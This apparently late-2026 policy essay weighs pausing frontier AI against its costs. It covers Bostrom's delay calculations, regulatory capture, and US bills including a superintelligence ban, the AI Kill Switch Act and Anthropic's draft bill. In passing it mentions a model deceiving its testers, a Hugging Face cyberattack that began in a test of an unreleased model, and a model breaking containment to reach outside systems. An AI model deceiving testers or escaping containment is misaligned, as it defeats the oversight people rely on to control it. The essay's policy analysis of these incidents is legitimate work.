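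Work could also move into secret government projects. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a pause with a national security exemption would push AI from civilian companies to the military. The military might focus more on destructive uses, allow less public oversight and perhaps do alignment research less competently. Governments have a strong motive to insist on such an exemption. Goldstein mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

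Nothing has really tested yet whether companies would leave. California's law is too light to drive anyone out. When the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic complied and stayed, but that order lasted less than three weeks. If a government imposed stricter rules, it could watch where companies build their next data centres and where their senior researchers go. It should be ready to change the rules if either starts to move.

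### Would the authority serve the wrong people?

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, thinks an authority over AI models is almost certain to end up hindering useful ones. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while California was considering SB 1047, he imagines how this might happen:

1. Legislators create an agency to prevent catastrophes, but few dangerous models appear and the staff want to prove their worth.
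2. Parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools lose pupils.
3. Teachers' unions ask legislators to act. The agency has no authority over education, but it regulates the general-purpose models that the parents use.
4. The agency decides that a developer's safety documents are inadequate and demands its records or helps bring a lawsuit.
5. Legislators reward the agency with more staff and wider powers.

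Ball chose schools only as an example, and thinks doctors or lawyers could use the agency the same way. His scenario is plausible because a general-purpose model affects so many professions. One of his readers replied that having no agency might be worse, since legislators would respond to the first big scandal by passing a broader law in a panic.

Large AI companies might benefit too, because they can afford lawyers and safety teams, and a demanding licence could stop new rivals from reaching the frontier. Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the industry it is meant to control. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, regarded the centralisation of power as the biggest threat from AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, he opposed rules that concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer corporations. Exempting small developers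 from the rules stops helping once one of them grows large enough to compete.

A government could also use a licensing law to punish a company it dislikes, although a fixed limit on compute would leave it less room to do so.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten observes that regulators tend to fail by blocking too much, and that someone who fears the end of the world might accept this. He cites drug approval, San Francisco's limits on new housing and American nuclear power, where almost no new plants opened for decades. Alexander says the country has had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, but a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979. The Boeing 737 MAX is another counterexample, because its regulator was too lenient. An agency could make both mistakes by harassing the makers of harmless tutoring software while approving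 a model that had deceived its testers.

Legislators can reduce these risks by limiting the authority to a short list of catastrophic harms and forbidding it to consider effects on jobs or schools. Funding it through fees set by law would make it harder for politicians to threaten its budget. If the authority also published its test results and reasons, outsiders could check whether its refusals followed the evidence or depended on which company was applying. These protections would be weaker if the evidence had to stay secret for security reasons.

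### Would delay cost more lives than it saved?

Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He notes that 170,000 people die every day and thinks aligned superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. A launch with an extinction risk of *x* raises life expectancy if

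(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

This doesn't mean that a 97% risk would be acceptable. Bostrom points out that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Most people who want a pause don't propose giving up superintelligence forever, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait.

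### A break-even for one year of delay

There are about 8 billion people alive. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point therefore saves, on average,

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives

About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would cost 60 million lives. It would break even if it lowered the extinction risk by

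60 / 80 = 0.75 percentage points

The required reduction is smaller if AI would prevent only some of the deaths:

| Share of deaths that superintelligence would prevent | Break-even for one year | Break-even for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 points | 7.5 points |
| Half | 0.38 points | 3.8 points |
| A tenth | 0.08 points | 0.75 points |

Slow clinical trials don't lower the cost of a year's delay, because each cure would still arrive a year later.

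Someone who puts the extinction risk at 2% and thinks a delay would halve it should accept a delay of up to 16 months, even if AI could prevent every death. The calculation supports a much longer delay for people who think the risk is much larger. *Plan A* would postpone superintelligence by ten years, and Eli Lifland estimates that it would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 47 percentage points compared with a race. Some takeovers might leave people alive, but the plan would break even if about one in six caused extinction.

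These figures leave out AI's benefits for people who aren't dying, such as higher incomes and less illness, which make delay more harmful. They also leave out the many benefits that don't require superintelligence. Koonin's examples include faster drug discovery and more accurate diagnosis. MIRI's draft agreement would let developers continue much of this work during a halt.

### Counting life-years

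Counting years instead of lives can change the result, because many of the people who die each year are old. Suppose ordinary medical progress would give each of them ten more years, or 600 million life-years in total. People killed in an extinction would lose about 40 years each, so each percentage point of extinction risk equals an expected loss of 80 million × 40 = 3.2 billion life-years. A year's delay then breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.6 / 3.2, or about 0.19 percentage points. If superintelligence would let everyone live for 1,400 years, those who died waiting would lose about as much as those killed by AI, and the break-even would return to about 0.75 points.

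Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch, given how quickly safety research reduces the risk:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the extinction risk today and *r* is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. Among 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people now alive will die several decades from now. His formula therefore greatly overstates the harm from short delays.

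The table compares his death rate with today's actual rate of about 0.78%, assuming that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Extinction risk today | Best delay with Bostrom's death rate | Best delay with today's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

Today's death rate is too low to use for long delays, because people now alive will grow old. The best delay probably lies between the two columns, but the difference between them is large enough that nobody should use this model to argue against waiting a few years.

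In Bostrom's analysis, caring less about the distant future or being averse to risk usually favours a longer wait. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor favours a shorter one, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. In his more detailed models, developers often do best to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for months or a few years to study it. Some alignment researchers want a similar late pause.

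A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems and has almost no relevance to policy. Bostrom replied that it covers one part of a more complete view. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

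### Counting future people

If people who haven't been born yet matter too, extinction is much worse. Suppose 80 billion more people would be born if humanity survived. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save an expected 880 million lives, and a year's delay would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.07 points. With a longer future, even tiny reductions in risk would justify the deaths during a delay.

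On this view, the main cost of waiting is that something else might destroy civilisation first. Alexander guessed in 2023 that AI had about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that without AI there was a more than 50% chance that people would be dead or in steep social decline within a century. A 50% chance over 100 years is about 0.7% a year. If even a small part of that risk were extinction that AI could have prevented, the break-even would be considerably higher.

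In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these two kinds of danger against each other. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more. The people who decide when to launch may therefore accept more risk than is good for future generations.

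Better evidence about AI medicine and alignment research would make these calculations more reliable. But it couldn't settle how much future people matter, so two people who agree on every risk may still disagree about how long to wait.

### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that governments might find a pause hard to end. Astral Codex Ten gives his examples of temporary bans that lasted, including bans on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. He thought an indefinite AI pause would either collapse, releasing a large overhang, or require increasingly harsh international pressure, and that if it did last, people would lose the benefits of advanced AI altogether.

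Bostrom suggests that a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Officials may find a reason to wait every time a launch date arrives, much as a swimmer who wants to swim may keep putting off entering cold water. These officials will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they lose little themselves by waiting. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company gives up some of its own lead, because that ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks a strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, and that the system enforcing it could become oppressive.

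Alexander considers a world dictatorship unlikely. Treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or don't carry them out, and he expects public support to disappear once a ban affects people's laptops. Koonin also thinks restraint probably can't last long, because doctors, farmers and software developers will all want better AI. A pause is most likely to last too long while training still takes huge data centres that governments can watch, and it becomes more likely to end too early as training gets cheaper.

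Legislators could make the pause expire after, say, two years unless they vote to renew it. That would prevent it from continuing through neglect, but companies would stockpile chips for the expiry date, and legislators might let the pause lapse before it was safe to proceed. A better law would also limit how fast training runs may grow once the pause ends and, before each vote, require an independent report on whether the risk had fallen. If several reports in a row showed no progress on alignment, legislators would have to decide whether more waiting was likely to help.

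## Is it wiser to ask for measures that can pass now?

People who want strict control of AI have to decide how much to ask for. They could propose modest laws that might pass soon and try to strengthen them later, or they could ask for what they think would prevent a catastrophe, even if few members of Congress would vote for it yet.

### Stepping stones or the full demand

Members of the House and the Senate have asked MIRI which legislation would help. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* separates laws that are "easier to pass today but less directly useful" from proposals that are harder to pass but would "substantially address the core issues." The easier laws would mainly serve as stepping stones, and MIRI has much more to say about the harder proposals. MIRI wrote its draft treaty for a world whose leaders have recognised the danger, and doesn't predict that such a treaty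 would pass tomorrow.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress start from much greater uncertainty. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They therefore want measures that meet five criteria:

- They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They don't slow the spread of existing AI, and ideally speed it up.
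- They are cheap or useful even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
- They don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The group recommends that CAISI set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes too risky. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into safety work and into spreading existing AI. The group also recommends a consortium to develop ways of verifying what AI chips are doing. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide work on this. The group thinks that without this preparation, governments will have no targeted way to slow AI and may pause it instead. It also fears that a public backlash could lead to crude measures, such as broad bans on data centres.

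These recommendations would cause little regret if AI turned out to be safer than people fear. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% would worry more that no strong law would pass in time.

In June, Amodei gave a more practical reason for modest requests. Most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, so safety advocates, including Anthropic, asked for measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible."

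In *A Moving Target*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that asking for small measures that can pass now is bad politics. He published the essay in July 2025, just after the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. He thinks it makes little sense to tell legislators that AI is the riskiest thing ever to happen and then ask for minimal rules. He also argues that a politician who wants to lead on an issue needs a solution to campaign for. Leicht concedes that some legislators will only ever support small measures, but he doubts they will build a coalition.

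Leicht didn't think advocates had a good large proposal either. They could name sensible first steps, but they couldn't say whether a comprehensive law should regulate models, finished products or companies, because the answer depended on how developers would build AI next. The EU AI Act and SB 1047 were each aimed at methods that soon changed. Leicht also considered laws that would take effect only once AI reached a certain capability, but he rejected them because companies could manipulate the tests and legislators get little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

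Advocates can now offer more proposals than they could in July 2025, including MIRI's draft agreement, *Plan A* and the proposed limit on each company's risk. But these plans conflict, so a legislator who asks what would be enough will still get several answers.

### When would a modest law do harm?

A modest law could use up political attention or persuade people that the government has dealt with the problem. How much that matters depends on whether a stronger law had a real chance of passing.

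Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modest law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a strong law by 20. The strong law has a probability *p* of passing, and passing the modest law first destroys a share *s* of that chance. If the two reductions simply add up, the modest law is worthwhile only if

*s* × *p* × 20 < 2, or *s* < 0.1 / *p*

| Chance of the strong law | Share of that chance the modest law can destroy before it does net harm |
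|---|---|
| 5% | All of it |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 80% | 12.5% |

Advocates risked little by asking for a modest law in 2023, when a strong one had almost no chance of passing. They risk more as Congress comes closer to passing a strong one. But if a modest law makes a strong one more likely, as supporters of an incremental approach expect, advocates lose nothing whenever they ask for it. The dispute is therefore mostly about how modest laws affect later ones.

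### The bills

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, unveiled the strictest bill on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced, permanent dissolution. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

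The definition of superintelligence needs work. The sponsors' summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A court might decide that this already describes some models on sale, which could require the agency to destroy them. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets the higher bar of exceeding human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, a capability nobody can yet test for reliably.

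*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules.

The AI Kill Switch Act has support from both parties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, a much more serious threat than California's $1 million maximum.

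But the bill might not apply to an attack like the one that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." The attack began in a test of an unreleased model. A system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered, so a new model might be exempt for months. Legislators could close these gaps with a few amendments, although companies would probably resist a shutdown power that applied to their internal research.

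Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says officials are very unlikely to use a shutdown power quickly enough against a cyberattack, and more likely to misuse it. He also fears "a false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to be safer. Supporters of much stricter laws have a similar worry about modest ones, but Thierer concludes that the government should do less.

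The FRONTIER Act, with its licensed auditors and emergency suspensions, began as a broader draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June. That draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years and, for the same period, preempted (overridden) state laws on how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but had not published new bill text by the 26th.

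### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

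Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could halt one on its own. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

Mowshowitz collects the reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would leave people less protected than existing law does. As he reads it, states could no longer suspend a model to protect their citizens from an imminent catastrophe, and the federal government would have to meet "an absurdly high bar" to do so. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, objected that Anthropic was offering much the same ideas as in June, despite everything that had happened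 over the summer.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder at first. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic some credit for proposing more than its rivals had. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly because it gave officials less power to write rules and order emergency shutdowns. He could see a reason to limit those powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them. Anthropic has grounds to fear this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its best models in June.

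### Does Anthropic's lobbying contradict its essays?

By 30 November, when Amodei published his five principles, Bullock had become much harsher. Common Dreams quotes his view that Anthropic's lobbying is consistent with wanting to race to recursive self-improvement "with as little oversight from democratically accountable bodies as possible." He doesn't believe the company wanted a strong bill and wrote a weak one by accident. He predicts it will keep opposing strong laws, but says he would love to be wrong.

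Anthropic had already answered critics of the draft in October. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying. Cimino made four main points:

- **State laws:** Congress should override them only with a very strong federal standard. Anthropic would revise the text to give states a clearer role, for instance in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.
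- **Blocking models:** Courts should act quickly in an emergency but also guard against abuse of the power.
- **Risk thresholds:** The figures of 50 people and $1 billion came directly from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.
- **This summer's incidents:** The draft already let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, and required a report when a model broke containment and reached outside systems. Anthropic was still working out how to turn ideas such as pacing into law.

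Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use but found the rest inadequate. He thinks the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

The draft conflicted with Amodei's later essay because it would have overridden important state laws. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted by Mowshowitz. Cimino's statement shows that Anthropic was already reconsidering some of this, but it does not explain why the company circulated a draft with such a narrow shutdown power shortly after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down.

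Bullock's broader claim, that all of Anthropic's past lobbying shows a wish to avoid oversight, is less convincing. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument," according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company also backed the California, New York and Illinois laws. Those laws require far less than Amodei now proposes, so they show that Anthropic will accept disclosure duties, but not that it would accept a regulator able to stop its training runs. The test Bullock proposed, a bill based on the five principles, would give much better evidence than the company's essays or its critics' predictions.

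### Which radical ideas have become mainstream?

Several proposals that had little political support in 2023 now have prominent backers:

| Idea | Early proposal | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow frontier AI | Open letter for a six-month pause, 2023 | Amodei and Altman support pacing; AI company employees want the means to do it |
| Let officials shut down a model | Miotti and Wasil's emergency drills, 2023 | A bill with support from both parties |
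| Let officials block training | Miotti and Wasil's gating, 2023 | One of Amodei's five principles |
| Ban superintelligence | Yudkowsky's article in TIME, 2023 | A bill with long odds |
| Stop frontier AI worldwide | Yudkowsky's article in TIME, 2023 | Detailed designs, but neither superpower has agreed |

The proposals that have advanced furthest let officials intervene when something goes wrong. An unconditional halt remains much less popular, and Amodei still rejects one. Politicians and companies have therefore adopted parts of the early proposals without accepting their conclusion that frontier development should stop.

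Incidents seem to have moved opinion most. Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced their bill, and Sanders's office used similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta to justify a ban. Mowshowitz says the attack made it possible to propose a power to halt internal use, which would once have been "a complete non-starter". In June, before the attack, Amodei cited the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that transparency was no longer enough.

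Advocates helped turn that concern into legislation. ControlAI and other safety groups backed the shutdown bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The sponsors had probably thought about a bill before OpenAI disclosed the attack, since two days is very little time to write one. This supports preparing strong proposals early, even when they have no immediate chance of passing. It doesn't show that demanding a full halt in 2023 made the shutdown bill possible, because the attack might have led to one anyway.

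Company positions mattered too, because legislators can more easily support a rule that industry leaders have requested. Company money has also become less of an obstacle. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections, according to a report that Mowshowitz quotes. He takes this as a sign that opponents of regulation are losing ground, though the report doesn't establish Meta's motive.

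Some proposals have gone to the courts instead of Congress. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order to stop further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, and to stop it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can make sure they are aligned. If a judge granted both requests, the result would be close to a pause for one company, without a new law.

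The modest state laws don't seem to have made legislators complacent, since members of Congress introduced much stronger bills within a year of California passing SB 53. But federal drafts have copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. California chose 50 people and $1 billion as thresholds for a law about disclosure and incident reports, and Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds for shutting down a model. Under that standard, officials could not have acted on the Hugging Face attack unless they could show that far worse harm was imminent. A compromise in an early law can therefore weaken later ones, even if the early law also makes them easier to write.

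### What do voters want?

Polls suggest that slowing AI is popular in principle. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation. Eighty percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, to developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The question didn't mention medical cures that might arrive later or competition with China, and either could have changed some answers.

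In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for that position, so the survey's wording deserves extra scrutiny. Both polls also predate the incidents of 2026. They measure what people prefer, not whether they would change their vote over it, which a member of Congress might care about more.

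There is some evidence that radical groups can help moderate ones. In 2022 the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments in which 2,772 participants read about imaginary groups within the same movement. When one group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and supported it more. A more radical agenda did not have this effect.

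This gives little reason to hope that a bill banning superintelligence will make milder bills look reasonable. Sanders and Casar have a radical aim but are pursuing it through ordinary legislation. The experiments also measured sympathy for activist groups, and a legislator choosing between two bills might react differently. A strict bill could still help in simpler ways, such as by getting a hearing or giving reporters a clear alternative to describe.

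### Trump and the new Congress

President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI as "negative forces", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, and mostly relies on voluntary agreements with companies. In December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, he accepted a channel for discussing AI incidents. But an opinion article in Common Dreams quotes him as saying of wider cooperation, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

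Yet his administration was willing to cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. It has been less willing to accept a permanent law that specifies when officials must act and gives companies a fair process.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 after what Oikonomikos Tachydromos' Greek news report *Anthropic: Καθυστερεί η προεκπαίδευση του νέου μοντέλου* (2026) calls a "blue wave" in the midterm elections. Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. He wants the shutdown bill passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January, and is also writing a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Several possible 2028 presidential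 candidates have also published AI plans, so the subject is likely to stay on the agenda.

Democrats won Congress, but they will still need Republican votes to pass a strict federal law. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote by prolonging debate. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out before the elections that this forced Republicans to seek Democratic votes for a law overriding the states. Democrats will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Unless he changes his mind, a national pause is very unlikely before his term ends in January 2029.

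A narrow shutdown power has a better chance of passing now, because it already has a Republican sponsor and leaves most AI development alone. Passing it quickly would also avoid reintroducing the bill in the new Congress. But supporters of strict measures have a reason to turn down some federal laws this month. Mowshowitz has warned against a deal in the outgoing Congress that trades important state laws for weak federal enforcement, since the next Congress may offer better terms.

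Advocates who wait for a better bill may face growing opposition now that Anthropic is publicly traded. Before the company's stock market listing in November, the opinion article in Common Dreams argued that once pension funds held its shares, millions of investors would have a reason to fight any slowdown. The article cited reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel. It called for the new Congress, within its first 100 days, to make a licence a condition of such listings, with power to pause training regardless of these contracts.

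What advocates concede in a bill matters more here than how much they ask for. They can support Lieu's shutdown power while saying it is far from enough, because passing it would not by itself stop Congress from passing something stronger. A federal law that stops states from going further is much riskier. If it proved too weak, states could not fill the gap, and advocates would need another act of Congress to fix it.
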